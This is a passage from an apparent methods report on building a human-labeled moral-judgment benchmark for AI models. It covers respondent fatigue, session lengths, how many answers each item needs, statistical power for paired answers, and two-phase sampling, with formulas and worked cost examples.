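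Retests are poor value for making a label more precise. When a person's two ratings correlate at .66, their average is as precise as 1.2 ratings from different people (1 divided by 0.83, the average of 1 and .66). A pair costs $0.39, which would buy more than two usable plain answers from new respondents.

Paired answers are more useful to a benchmark that tries to predict individuals' answers than to one that predicts the share of people giving each answer. Toubia and colleagues built AI "digital twins", models that try to answer as a particular participant would, and compared the twins' accuracy with the participants' own. On the repeated tasks, most of which concerned biases in reasoning and not moral values, people's second answers matched their first with an accuracy of 81.7 percent. That figure is a useful yardstick, but a model can exceed it. If people slip one time in ten on a yes-or-no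 question, they match their earlier answer 82 percent of the time, while a model that always gives their settled opinion would match 90 percent of their answers.

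## How many items one person can answer

The prices so far assume that a respondent's fortieth answer is as good as the first. Doubling the number of items in a session halves the preparation time per answer, because people give consent and read the instructions only once, but this saving is lost if they stop reading the items halfway through.

*Fatigue* is the loss of energy and concentration during a long task. *Satisficing* means giving an acceptable answer to save effort. *Surely Shorter is Better?* (Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2025) reports that Krosnick, who introduced the term to survey research, traced satisficing to difficult questions, limited ability and low motivation. Respondents can satisfice from the first item without being tired, but a long session gives them more reason to do it.

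### How to tell that people have stopped trying

*When Respondents Don't Care Anymore* (2023) describes people who answer carefully up to a certain item and carelessly after that, so an attention check near the start will miss them.

Speed is the most obvious sign of careless answering. *Careless responding detection revisited* reports that response times were very effective at separating careless from careful respondents in earlier experiments. Prolific can automatically reject exceptionally fast submissions (Sinha, 2025, *Prolific in 2025*), but the total time can hide rushed answers near the end. Someone who spends 35 seconds on each of 20 vignettes and five seconds on each of the next 14 finishes in 13 minutes instead of 20, which is fast but plausible. The survey should therefore time every item. Five seconds is too short to read Dana's vignette, so a rating given that fast can't be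 a judgment of what she did.

Long runs of identical answers are another sign of careless answering, though this test misses a respondent who clicks 1-2-3-4-5 over and over. A run can also be sincere if ten vignettes in a row describe something cruel, so a benchmark should mix mild and serious cases. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, a review of studies that survey the same people repeatedly, describes one small study in which answers became more neutral over the months. Such a drift on a five-point scale would make clear wrongs look debatable.

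People can also keep responding after they stop paying attention. *Understanding the Relationship Between Ecological Momentary Assessment Methods, Sensed Behavior, and Responsiveness* pooled studies that prompted people to answer short questions during their daily lives. Response rates held steady while answers became more uniform. High retention is therefore poor evidence that later answers are good.

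Skipped questions and falling agreement between respondents are harder to interpret. A survey that requires answers has no skipped questions, and people may disagree about Dana for good reasons. The most useful check is to show items in random order and compare ratings of the same vignette early and late in a session. If people answer more randomly late in a session, the share who condemn the notice will move toward one half.

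Fatigue may also bias answers in one direction. *Moral fatigue* (2019) reports two experiments, with 196 and 187 participants, in which people who had just done a tiring mental task were less willing to permit harmful acts with good consequences, such as killing one person to save five. The effect disappeared when the question was about saving the five rather than killing the one. Dana's question concerns the harmful act, so a tired sample might judge her more harshly. Randomizing the order of items spreads this bias evenly across them and makes it measurable, but does not remove it. In a benchmark of 1,000 items with 100 answers each, about 50,000 answers come from each half of a session, so comparing the halves should reveal even a shift of one percentage point.

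### The evidence on fatigue

People seem to answer 30 quick choices with little loss of quality. *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2018) found "detectable but quite limited" increases in satisficing over 30 choices between two invented presidential candidates. A table described each pair by 4 to 20 attributes, always including party and education. If people had started choosing at random, these two attributes would have predicted their choices less well. Among 4,921 MTurk workers, the effect of party fell from 26 percentage points on the first choice to 24 on the second, and was still 23 on the thirtieth. However, this test would not have detected people who stopped weighing the other attributes and picked by party alone.

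Hanson and colleagues tested much longer questionnaires by inviting 4,000 Austrian households to a survey announced as lasting either 35 or 50 minutes. Both versions took about ten minutes longer than announced. Of the 121 questions that appeared in both, people skipped an average of 3.4 in the long version and 3.2 in the short one. The last part of each version contained 21 questions about personal values, and people's answers to these were no more uniform in the long version. However, both groups may have been tired by then, and the people most averse to long surveys had probably declined to take part. The response rate was 34 percent for the long version and 38 percent for the short one. Hanson and colleagues also cite an experiment by Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in which people gave faster, shorter and more uniform answers to questions near the end of a survey.

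The clearest evidence of decline comes from *Exhaustive or Exhausting?* (Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2022). Interviewers questioned people in rural Liberia and Malawi for about two and a half hours, asking three blocks of questions in random order, so the same question could come as much as half an hour earlier or later. Jeong and colleagues estimate that an extra hour of interviewing makes people 10 to 64 percent more likely to leave something out, depending on the kind of question. When people had to list things themselves, such as gifts of money to others, they named 26 to 64 percent fewer items per extra hour. When the interviewer went through a fixed list, such as 35 foods, they were only 10 to 19 percent more likely to report nothing for an item. Total reported food spending fell by a quarter.

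Phone interviews of 30 to 40 minutes showed effects of similar size, even though the respondents had been through several rounds and knew the questions. Jeong and colleagues take this as a sign of mental strain, because people who had learned that a "no" saves them follow-up questions would have said "no" from the start, not just toward the end. But people also left out things that are hard to forget, which suggests that some did so to save effort.

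Labeling projects last weeks rather than hours, and the two best-documented ones had opposite results. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled seven batches of 500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the last, on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement by chance. The average number of identical labels in a row grew from about 1.4 to between 1.7 and 1.9.

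Speed does not explain the drop in agreement. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth, when their speed had leveled off. The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet. Agreement was 98 when all three students labeled a tweet within a minute and 65 when they did so more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute the drop to exams and deadlines, which spread the later work over weeks. But agreement of 98 is suspiciously high for tweets that are often ambiguous, and students who labeled the same tweet in the same minute may have been sitting together, although the software hid their labels from one another.

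In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) found hardly any decline in accuracy among MTurk workers who described images, wrote questions about them or checked other people's answers. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy fell from 97.9 to 96.6 percent on descriptions and rose from 88.1 to 89.0 percent on checking between the start and end of their time on the project. The wording of the descriptions became slightly more repetitive. A worker's first five tasks predicted the quality of the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) reports that people became faster with practice, while agreement between them barely changed.

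### Why the results differ

Freedom to stop probably explains part of the contrast. Hata's workers could leave whenever they were tired or bored, and those who stayed for 100 tasks had chosen to. The Setswana students had a fixed quota and exams to prepare for, and the Liberian and Malawian respondents had an interviewer waiting for the next answer. Pay and familiarity also matter, because crowd workers answer surveys for money every week and risk having careless work rejected, unlike villagers who have agreed to an interview.

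The tasks also differ in how much effort a person saves by answering carelessly. Picking a candidate takes one click whether or not the respondent thinks about it, but leaving a gift of money off a list saves some talking. Rating Dana is like picking a candidate, and writing a reason is like making the open list. So the reasons will probably get shorter and vaguer well before the ratings get worse.

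None of these studies closely matches the task of reading and reasoning about moral cases. The 21 value questions in Austria come nearest in subject, but each is only a sentence or two. Bansak and colleagues' task is similar in format and pay, but they warn that people may tire sooner when judging something less familiar than a candidate, such as a complex policy proposal. A briefed vignette is more like a policy proposal than a candidate. No published study appears to have measured how many reflective moral items a person can answer before quality falls, so any limit is a judgment based on these related studies.

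### From minutes to items

Revilla and Höhne (2020), in *How long do respondents think online surveys should be?*, asked members of two German panels for the ideal and maximum length of an online survey. The average ideal was 13 to 15 minutes, and the average maximum was 24 to 29 minutes. The median maximum was 20 minutes in three of the four groups and 25 in the other. Individual answers ranged from zero to 12 hours. People who enjoyed the survey accepted longer ones.

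A limit of 20 minutes is cautious for paid workers. The 100 Prolific workers surveyed in *Longitudinal Loyalty* (Soprano, Roitero and colleagues, 2024) preferred sessions of almost exactly an hour on average when a study had several sessions. But workers who are willing to stay for an hour may not read carefully for that long. The table converts session lengths into whole items.

| Session | Plain answers (35 s) | Justified answers (95 s) | Separately briefed answers (136 s) |
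|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 17 | 6 | 4 |
| 15 minutes | 25 | 9 | 6 |
| 20 minutes | 34 | 12 | 8 |
| 30 minutes | 51 | 18 | 13 |
| 60 minutes | 102 | 37 | 26 |

These numbers are upper limits, because they leave no time for consent, instructions or questions about the respondent. If those take five minutes, a 20-minute session holds as many items as the 15-minute row shows. With two comprehension questions after each briefing, the session holds five briefed items. Sharing briefings between items helps far more than shortening the preparation. If each briefing serves five items, 20 items fit into 20 minutes.

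Real studies with demanding moral items have asked even less of each participant. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, the median participant spent 308 seconds on two dilemmas requiring written responses, or 154 seconds on each. The middle half of participants took between 107 and 227 seconds per dilemma. The background questionnaire took another 156 seconds. With the same training and questionnaire, a 20-minute session would fit four dilemmas.

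Other studies have taken well over 20 minutes per person. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) had Prolific participants read 30 scenarios and give 17 ratings of each, which took a median of 60 minutes in a ten-person pilot. The researchers chose 30 partly to keep people engaged, but they based that number on judgment rather than a measured limit. The *DICES Dataset* (2023) includes safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations by 123 people, each of whom rated all 350. At the median of two minutes per conversation, that is almost 12 hours of work per person. The researchers flagged 19 of the 123 as unreliable, though not necessarily because of fatigue.

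### Giving each person a random subset

One person can't realistically rate 10,000 items, since even plain answers would take 97 hours. A survey can instead give each respondent a small random selection of items, prioritizing those with the fewest answers so far. Survey researchers call this a matrix design. Each item still gets answers from 100 different people, and no item always comes last.

The drawback is that hardly any two people answer the same items. If 125,000 respondents each receive eight of 10,000 items, only about one pair of respondents in 156 shares an item. For 93 percent of item pairs, no one rates both items. The benchmark can then show what share of people condemn Dana and what share condemn the girl who laughs at her classmate, but not whether the same people condemn both. In the chatbot dataset, by contrast, all 104 reliable raters judged every pair of conversations.

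Comparisons between items also become less precise when different people rate each item, because some people are stricter than others. Much of that difference cancels out when the same people rate both. If a person's ratings of different vignettes correlate at 0.3 (an illustrative figure), separate groups need 143 people per item to compare two average ratings as precisely as one shared group of 100.

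Having everyone answer a few of the same items can recover part of what is lost. Adding three plain vignettes to a session of eight briefed items takes 105 seconds and costs 47 cents, or about six cents per briefed answer. Researchers can then see who rates strictly and adjust for it, although three items give only a rough measure of each person's strictness.

Each respondent should get a new selection of items. If the bundles are fixed and Dana's vignette always appears beside a case of torture, all 100 respondents will judge her against the torturer. Fixed bundles would be feasible, since Sinha describes a Prolific tool that splits a large dataset into as many as 30,000 separate tasks within one study, and 1,250 bundles of eight items would fit easily. Only items that share a briefing should always appear together, because that saves reading time.

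Splitting a survey does not necessarily make it easier to recruit people. Hanson and colleagues cite a test in the 2017 European Values Study, where versions with only some of the questions had about the same response rate as the full questionnaire. In another study they cite, a single 30-minute survey got a higher response rate than the same questions in two 15-minute parts.

### A million answers

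A benchmark of 10,000 items with 100 answers each needs a million usable answers. At eight briefed items per session, this takes 125,000 sessions, or 139,000 if 90 percent of answers are usable. The table assumes that 90 percent of answers are usable in every session and that 90 percent of people return for the retest.

Sinha reports that Prolific's participants spent over eight million hours on studies and tasks in 2025, or about 22,000 hours a day. The last column illustrates the case where the benchmark attracts 2 percent of that time.

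| Design | Items per 20-minute session | Sessions | Hours of participants' time | Days of collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 34 | 33,000 | 10,900 | 25 |
| Plain, with a retest | 34 | 73,000 | 24,300 | 56 |
| Justified | 12 | 93,000 | 30,900 | 70 |
| Briefed, five items per briefing | 20 | 56,000 | 18,500 | 42 |
| Separately briefed | 8 | 139,000 | 46,300 | 106 |

Even the slowest design would use less than 1 percent of a year's activity on the platform, but the number of different people is a tighter limit. Osbourne (2026), in *What's New*, reports that as of June 2026 Prolific had over 350,000 people active in the past 90 days, including 134,000 in the United States and 58,000 in the United Kingdom. An American benchmark with separate briefings would therefore need more sessions than Prolific has active Americans.

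The pool changes quickly. Osbourne gave a total of 245,000 people in April and 330,000 in a July update. Not all of these people are available for any one study. Prolific's filter for recently active participants includes people who only logged in, and if the pool figure uses the same definition, some members may not have taken a study for months.

Inviting people back solves the shortage. If 95 percent of participants return for each of five weekly sessions, as in the Prolific retention experiment, the average person completes 4.5 sessions. The benchmark then needs about 31,000 people, just under a quarter of the active Americans. Each would answer up to 40 briefed items over a month.

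Some workers would accept a much heavier schedule. Soprano and colleagues asked workers how many days they would commit to a study with one 15-minute session a day, and the average answer on Prolific was 29 days. At six briefed items a day, someone who took part for 29 days would answer 174 items, and about 6,400 people could finish the benchmark in a month.

That plan is too optimistic. A few enthusiasts can raise an average considerably. More of the Prolific workers preferred weekly sessions (40 percent) than daily ones (35 percent), and when they gave reasons for declining a study with repeated sessions, 85 percent of their answers cited its overall length. Soprano and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the same workers were invited every day for 20 days and the number who returned fell sharply. A weekly schedule is safer, and it gives researchers time to check one round before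 paying for the next.

Relying heavily on the same people creates a bias that more answers cannot fix. In each of the three projects that Hata and colleagues studied, the busiest fifth of workers did about 90 percent of the work. Of the long-term workers who answered a follow-up survey, 73 percent were women, and long-term workers were also older than the workforce as a whole. Suppose that 75 percent of the busiest fifth condemn Dana's notice, compared with 70 percent of everyone else. In the whole pool, 71 percent condemn it, but if the busiest fifth supply 90 percent of the answers, the label will be 74.5 percent. The same people would pull thousands of other labels toward their own views, even though each item had answers from 100 different respondents.

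Without a cap on sessions, the work goes to the people who check the platform most often. A cap prevents this but requires recruiting more people. With a cap of five sessions, no one can supply more than 40 of the million answers, and quotas for age, sex and education can keep early finishers from filling all the places.

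## How many people must answer each item

The examples so far have mostly used K = 100, but the right number depends on what the label is for. Five to 25 answers are usually enough to identify the majority verdict, unless people are split almost evenly. A benchmark that reports what share of people condemn Dana's notice needs about 100 answers, as do most model comparisons that use such shares. To show that a briefing or a week's delay moved opinion on one item by five points, researchers need about 470 people to answer it twice.

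### The majority verdict

The table shows how often the majority in a random sample matches the majority in the population. The sample sizes are odd numbers, which rules out ties.

| Share of population who condemn the act | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 25 | K = 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 55% | 55% | 59% | 69% | 84% |

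*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) reports that most researchers use only one to five raters per item. That is enough for items on which a large majority agrees. On an item that splits the public 55 to 45, the majority of even 101 answers will differ from the public's majority about one time in six. For such items, it would be better to report the percentage who chose each answer than to buy more answers, because a model that sides with 45 percent of the public has hardly made a mistake.

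### A share of the population

The *margin of error* is the distance on either side of the sample's share within which the population's share should lie for 95 samples out of 100:

**margin of error = 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ K)**

| K | Margin for a share near one half |
|---|---|
| 5 | ±44 points |
| 25 | ±20 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 400 | ±5 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many people. The figure for K = 5 is a rough approximation because five answers can only produce shares of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent. If all five people agree, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero.

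MeasuringU's *Sample Sizes for Comparing Dependent Proportions* points out that sampling error is largest at a share of one half, so a sample large enough for that share is large enough for any other. If 90 percent condemn the notice, 100 answers give a margin of ±6 points. These margins cover only random sampling error. They leave out any bias from using volunteers on a platform, as well as slips, which in the earlier example turned a true 80 percent into 74 percent however many people answered.

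Estimating an average rating takes fewer people than estimating the percentage who answer yes, because most ratings fall closer to their average than yes-or-no answers do. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), Prolific participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how likely one statement made another. After attention checks, each of the 210 items had 25 to 30 ratings. With an illustrative standard deviation of 25 points, 28 ratings would estimate an item's average to within about 9 points. The same number of yes-or-no answers would estimate the percentage answering yes to within about 19 points.

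Estimating answers for subgroups raises K quickly. If a fifth of respondents are over 65, a sample of 100 contains 20 of them, and the estimated share of over-65s who give a particular answer has a margin of error of ±22 points. Reducing that to ±10 takes 100 people over 65, which means 500 respondents in a sample that mirrors the population. For a group that makes up 5 percent of the population, it takes 2,000 respondents. It is cheaper to recruit 100 members of the small group directly and give each of their answers less weight in the overall label.

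Detecting a difference between groups takes still more people. *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from MRC CBU, a research unit in Cambridge, lists 389 people per group for an 80 percent chance (the study's *power*) of detecting a difference between 50 and 60 percent. Detecting a difference between 50 and 70 percent takes 95 per group.

*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examined how reliably researchers can measure polarization in an item's ratings and trace it to groups of annotators. Reliability improved little beyond 20 annotators per item, and some variability remained however many there were. This result concerns how ratings cluster, so a benchmark that reports the share of each group giving an answer cannot rely on it to choose a sample size. Twenty people split into two equal groups give each group's share only to within 31 percentage points.

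Researchers can still learn about groups from small samples if they average over many items. Ten older people per item are too few to show how older people judge Dana, but averaging over 200 vignettes about housing could show whether older people tend to be harsher on landlords. This works best if different people answer each item, since the same ten unusually strict people would otherwise skew the results for all 200.

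### A comparison of two models

Researchers often score a model by the average gap between its share and the human share on each item. Random error in the human shares inflates this score, because a human share ten points too high and one ten points too low both add to the gap. The table shows the average gaps that three models would get on items where the population is evenly split. It assumes the researcher has asked each model often enough to know its share exactly.

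| K | Perfect model | Model off by 5 points | Model off by 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 | 19 | 22 |
| 25 | 8 | 9 | 16 |
| 100 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 400 | 2 | 5 | 15 |

With five answers per item, a perfect model and one that is off by five points get the same score. A model that is off by 15 points looks only slightly worse. With 100 answers, the three are easy to tell apart.

The study of forum dilemmas by Russo and colleagues used about 32 human verdicts per dilemma and the same number of answers from each model. On an evenly split dilemma, sampling noise would produce an average gap of 0.10 between the human and model shares, even if the model matched human opinion exactly. The gap of 0.25 they found for the GPT models is too large to be mostly noise. But as models get closer to human opinion, noise will make up more of the gap that such a benchmark measures.

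A researcher can remove this inflation by squaring each gap and subtracting the amount that sampling adds. That amount averages share × (1 − share) ÷ K, and the researcher can estimate it from the answers as observed share × (1 − observed share) ÷ (K − 1). The remaining errors on different items cancel out in the average, so a large benchmark can use fewer answers per item, although the individual labels remain as imprecise as before.

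#### Simulations that favor more answers per item

Homan and colleagues used simulations to find out how many answers a comparison needs. They fitted a statistical model to each of seven datasets of human ratings, mostly of offensive or hateful text. Each model draws an average and a spread for every item, then draws individual ratings around that average, so it can simulate any number of items and raters.

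Homan and colleagues then simulated two AI models. Model A draws its ratings from the same distribution as the people, so no real model could do better. Model B is the same except that its average on each item is off by a random amount, up to a limit they set. The benchmark is large enough if a significance test at the 5 percent level can distinguish A from B.

With 1,000 items, a comparison by average absolute error needed at least 25 ratings per item, so the 5 to 10 that even careful projects collect were too few. For a fixed total number of ratings, using fewer items with more ratings each usually worked better. When B was off by up to 0.1, 100 ratings per item (K = 100) gave the clearest result in six of the seven datasets. The total number of ratings needed in those six ranged from 2,000 to 100,000.

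Two features of the simulation make K = 100 look better than it would be for a value benchmark. First, Homan and colleagues raised the number of answers from the models along with the number from people, so some of the benefit came from asking the models more often, which costs very little. Second, the simulation treats items as interchangeable. In the dataset that needed 2,000 ratings, K = 100 left just 20 items, and that would be too few vignettes to represent the range of moral questions a benchmark is supposed to cover.

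The result also depends on the score. A researcher can count the items on which each model comes closer to the human average, instead of averaging the gaps. Homan and colleagues conclude that this count benefits more from extra items, because a small change in one model's error rarely changes which model is closer. But their own figures are less clear, since K = 100 was the best choice for this count in the same six datasets when B was off by up to 0.1.

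Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the method to categorical answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and tested from 1 to 500 answers per item. For scoring models against the majority verdict, one or two answers per item were best in four of the five datasets. In the fifth, which had 12 answer categories, 100 were best. In one example with 2,500 answers in total, the better model scored higher in 86 percent of simulations when 2,500 items had one answer each. That fell to 41 percent when 25 items had 100 answers each, probably because two models often tie on so few items.

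For scoring models against the full spread of answers, the best K was between 40 and 240, and no dataset needed more than 1,000 answers in total. In one dataset, however, the best design was 250 answers at K = 240, which covers only a single item. Pandita and colleagues have not tested their recommendations on newly collected data. When they looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the smallest p-value, the best K for the same score fell to between 1 and 8, so the case for a very large K depends partly on the choice of statistical test.

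#### When the same people rate many items

These simulations treat every answer as independent. In real datasets, most people rate several items, and someone who is strict about one is often strict about others. If the same five people rate 1,000 vignettes and they happen to be unusually strict, all 1,000 labels shift in the same direction, and adding more vignettes doesn't correct the shift.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* measured the effect with the DICES safety ratings, where every rater judged every conversation. One version of the simulation drew a new set of raters for each conversation, while another drew people and kept each person's ratings together. For average absolute error, the best K rose from 40 in the first version to 100 in the second. The true optimum could be higher, since 100 was the highest value tried.

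These figures come from a test that scrambled 30 percent of the worse model's answers. With 20 percent scrambled, the best K rose only from 80 to 100, but the total number of answers needed rose from 1,000 to 2,500. In a dataset of toxic comments, where the same people rated batches of 20, the best K rose from 9 to 20 at the higher level of scrambling and from 8 to 10 at the lower one.

A benchmark that gives each respondent a small random sample of 10,000 items is closer to the version with fresh raters, because almost all pairs of items have few respondents in common. It loses that advantage if a small group of regular respondents supplies most of the answers, which is another reason to cap the number of sessions per person.

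#### The opposite result from machine translation

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) recommend a single rating per item. They had professional translators mark the errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, with three translators rating each translation. They then simulated many smaller studies by sampling these ratings. They counted a ranking as stable if every pair of systems that differed significantly in one study came out in the same order in a second.

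For the same number of ratings, rating each document once gave consistently more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. Riley and colleagues explain that the better choice depends on whether ratings vary more between documents or between raters. They caution that their raters were experts and that they collected only three ratings per item, so the result does not rule out a benefit from collecting 50 or 100 ratings per item.

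The type of score probably accounts for much of the disagreement with Homan and colleagues. A translation system's score is a simple average of ratings, and a harsh rating of one document cancels out a lenient rating of another. A value benchmark has a comparable score if it reports how often people agree with the model's verdict. The sampling variance of such an average is:

**variance = (B + W ÷ K) ÷ N**

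B is the variance between items, or how much the true level of agreement differs from one item to the next. W is the variance between people's answers to the same item. Raising K, the number of answers per item, reduces only the error in the average that comes from W, while raising N, the number of items, reduces the error from both. For a fixed total of N × K answers, K = 1 therefore always gives the most precise average. Suppose that people agree with the model 70 percent of the time and that W is four times B. With one answer for each of 10,000 items, the average has a margin of about ±0.9 points. With 100 answers for each of 100 items, the margin is about ±4 points.

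When the score is an average of absolute gaps, errors in the human shares do not cancel out, so a small K hides real differences between models. Korn and Welty give roughly the same rule, that matching a majority verdict takes more items, while matching the range of opinion takes more raters.

All of these studies count answers and ignore the cost of preparing items. When an item needs its own briefing, it no longer makes sense to collect one answer and move on. The cheapest design for a simple average is then:

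**K = √((cost per item ÷ cost per answer) × (W ÷ B))**

If a briefing costs $80, each informed answer costs $0.67, and W is again four times B, the best K is about 22. Sharing the briefing across five items lowers both the cost per item and the cost per answer, and the best K drops to about 15. So even a benchmark whose score favors breadth should collect a fair number of answers per item once it has paid for a briefing.

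Training a model on human answers may take fewer answers per item than testing one. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained language models to predict how people split over whether one sentence follows from another. The data had 100 answers per item, and Kohli trained models on subsets of them but tested every model against all 100. Ten answers per item gave 87 to 95 percent of the possible improvement in matching the split, while learning which items divide people took 20 to 50. A model in training can make up for noise in one item by learning from 2,000 others, but a benchmark label depends only on the answers to its own item.

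### A change in people's answers

Researchers can test whether reflection changes answers by asking the same people twice or by comparing two separate groups. Asking the same people twice usually takes far fewer participants.

Suppose 15 percent of people change their answer about Dana after reading a briefing, close to the 14 percent who switched sides in the week-long retest of moral dilemmas. If 10 percent move toward condemning her and 5 percent move away, the net shift is 5 points. About 470 people must answer before and after the briefing to give an 80 percent chance of detecting this shift at the 5 percent level, meaning a false alarm in one test in 20 when nothing has changed. With separate groups, one briefed and one not, each group needs about 1,560 people if opinion is near an even split.

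McNemar's test, the statistical test for paired answers, uses only the people who switched. *power pairedproportions*, a manual entry for the statistics program Stata, applies it to 433 American men who reported their votes in 2004 and 2008. Of these, 54 switched from Republican to Democrat and 16 the other way. The other 363 voted for the same party both times, so they give no information about the direction of change. The net shift of 38 men, or 8.8 percentage points, was far too large to be chance, and a new study would need only 162 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of that size.

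A good approximation for the number of people who have to answer twice is:

**people ≈ 7.85 × share who change ÷ (net shift)²**

The constant 7.85 corresponds to 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level. The table gives more exact results, rounded to the nearest five.

| Design | Net shift of 5 points | Net shift of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Same people, 10% change | 310 | 75 |
| Same people, 15% change | 470 | 115 |
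| Same people, 20% change | 625 | 155 |
| Same people, 30% change | 940 | 235 |
| Separate groups, people in each | 1,565 | 390 |

Pairing helps because each person's general outlook affects both answers, so subtracting one from the other removes it. Two separate groups also differ by chance in who is in them, which can easily hide a shift of five points. The advantage of pairing depends on how stable people's answers are. In an example from Stata, a study follows 100 voters as one party's share drops from 53 to 43 percent. The study has an 87 percent chance of detecting the drop if the correlation between voters' first and second votes is 0.8, but only a 35 percent chance if it is 0.2. If everyone answered at random both times, half would change their answer, and a paired study would need as many answers as two separate groups, though from half as many people.

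Paired answers can also mislead in ways that the sample sizes don't reflect. If people condemn Dana more often on the second occasion, the cause may be the briefing, the passage of time or having seen the vignette before. People may also stick to their first answer to appear consistent, which would conceal an effect. A control group that answers twice without a briefing can separate the effect of the briefing from that of repetition. Comparing the changes in the two groups takes about 940 people in each, or some 3,760 answers, while two separate groups who answer only once need about 3,130 answers in total. Random assignment to separate groups is therefore often the simpler way to measure the effect of a briefing or a request for reasons. Measuring how stable people's answers are still requires asking the same people again.

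#### Why repeated answers do not replace people

Because repeated answers come from the same people, they help measure change but barely improve an estimate of the share of a population that gives a particular answer. Differences between people are the main source of uncertainty in that estimate, and asking one person again provides no information about anyone else.

Asking the same people again therefore makes a label only slightly more precise, as the retest figures showed, and further repeats add little. A 15 percent rate of change near an even split implies a correlation of about 0.7 between a person's repeated answers. At that correlation, even if 100 people answered often enough to average out all their slips, the label would be only as precise as one from 143 people who answered once (100 ÷ 0.7). The margin of error would fall from ±9.8 points to ±8.2, whereas asking 200 people once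 would reduce it to ±6.9.

#### One item or the whole benchmark

With 100 pairs of answers and 15 percent of people changing their answers, a study can reliably detect a shift on a single item only if it is about 11 points or more. Averaging over many items makes much smaller shifts detectable. Fifty vignettes with 100 pairs each give 5,000 pairs, enough to estimate the average shift to within about 1 point if the pairs were independent. The true margin is somewhat wider because each person answers several vignettes. An average can also hide changes in opposite directions, for instance if briefings make people harsher on landlords and more lenient toward tenants.

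Testing every item separately in a large benchmark also produces false alarms. If reflection changed nothing, 1,000 tests at the 5 percent level would still flag about 50 items. A stricter level avoids most of these but needs more people. At a level of 0.005 percent, which would produce one false alarm in 20 such benchmarks, detecting the five-point shift in Dana's case would take about 1,440 people answering twice instead of 470. It is cheaper to test the average first, then repeat the study with new respondents on the items that seem to have changed most.

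## Collecting reflective answers for only some of the items

Researchers can collect plain answers on every item and reflective answers on a random subset. They can then measure how far reflection moves the labels on average in the subset and correct the whole benchmark's average by that amount. Statisticians call this *two-phase sampling* and use it when an easy measurement is correlated with a harder one. Ahmed and Bonham (1982), in *Optimum Allocation in Multivariate Double Sampling for Biomass Estimation*, used it to estimate the weight of plants on Colorado rangeland. Clipping and weighing a plot took ten times as long as judging it by eye. The plan that met their precision targets with the least work was to judge 672 plots by eye and clip 99.

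### Correcting the plain average

The simplest version is the *difference estimator*:

**corrected average = plain average of all items + average of (reflective label − plain label) in the subset**

Suppose a benchmark has 200 vignettes about housing, and on average 62 percent of people condemn the act in plain answers. The researcher collects informed answers on 40 vignettes chosen at random. For those 40, the average is 60 percent with plain answers and 55 percent with informed ones. The briefings lowered the average by 5 points, and subtracting 5 from 62 gives a corrected average of 57 percent for all 200.

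The 40 informed labels alone would have given 55 percent, because the subset happened to contain slightly milder cases than the rest. That estimate would also have been much less precise. If informed labels have a standard deviation of 25 points across vignettes, 40 of them estimate the average of all 200 to within 7 points. The corrected average is accurate to within 3 points if the differences between informed and plain labels have a standard deviation of 11 points.

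The textbook chapter *Two-phase random sampling* gives a slightly more flexible version, the *regression estimator*:

**corrected average = reflective average in the subset + b × (plain average of all items − plain average in the subset)**

Here b is the slope of the line that best predicts reflective labels from plain ones. With a slope of 0.8, the example gives 55 + 0.8 × 2, or 56.6 percent. With a slope of 1, the two estimators are the same. *Collaborative Sampling for Estimating a Mean*, a guide from the US national laboratory PNNL, advises plotting the two measurements against each other to check that a straight line fits.

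The subset has to be chosen at random. The textbook describes a European soil survey that took about 22,000 sites from a larger land survey, but each site's selection probability was either zero or unknown. Statisticians therefore can't use the sampling design to correct the survey's averages. A researcher who writes briefings only for the most interesting vignettes will have the same problem, since briefings probably matter most for those vignettes.

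### How many items need reflective answers

A benchmark's items are usually a sample of all the questions it could have asked. If the goal is to estimate the average over that wider range, the variance of the corrected average is:

**variance = S² × [(1 − ρ²) ÷ n + ρ² ÷ N]**

S² is the variance of reflective labels between items, n is the number of items with reflective labels, and ρ is the correlation between plain and reflective labels across items. Adding plain items reduces only the part of the error that plain labels can predict. Minimizing this variance for a fixed budget, with the cost function that Ahmed and Bonham take from Cochran's sampling textbook, gives the best share of items to follow up:

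**n ÷ N = √[(1 − ρ²) × c′ ÷ (ρ² × c)]**

A plain label costs c′ and a reflective one costs c. If a reflective label costs five times as much and ρ is 0.9, the share of items that get reflective labels is √(0.19 ÷ 4.05), or 22 percent.

The cost ratio of informed to plain answers is about five when each briefing costs $20 to prepare. At K = 100 and a 90 percent yield, an informed label costs $87 and a plain one $17. Plain labels for 500 items cost $8,600 and informed labels for 108 of them cost $9,400, for a total of $18,000. Reaching the same precision with informed labels alone would take 296 items and cost $25,800, so two-phase sampling saves 30 percent.

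It saves money only if the correlation is high enough. With R standing for the cost ratio c ÷ c′, the condition is:

**ρ > 2√R ÷ (R + 1)**

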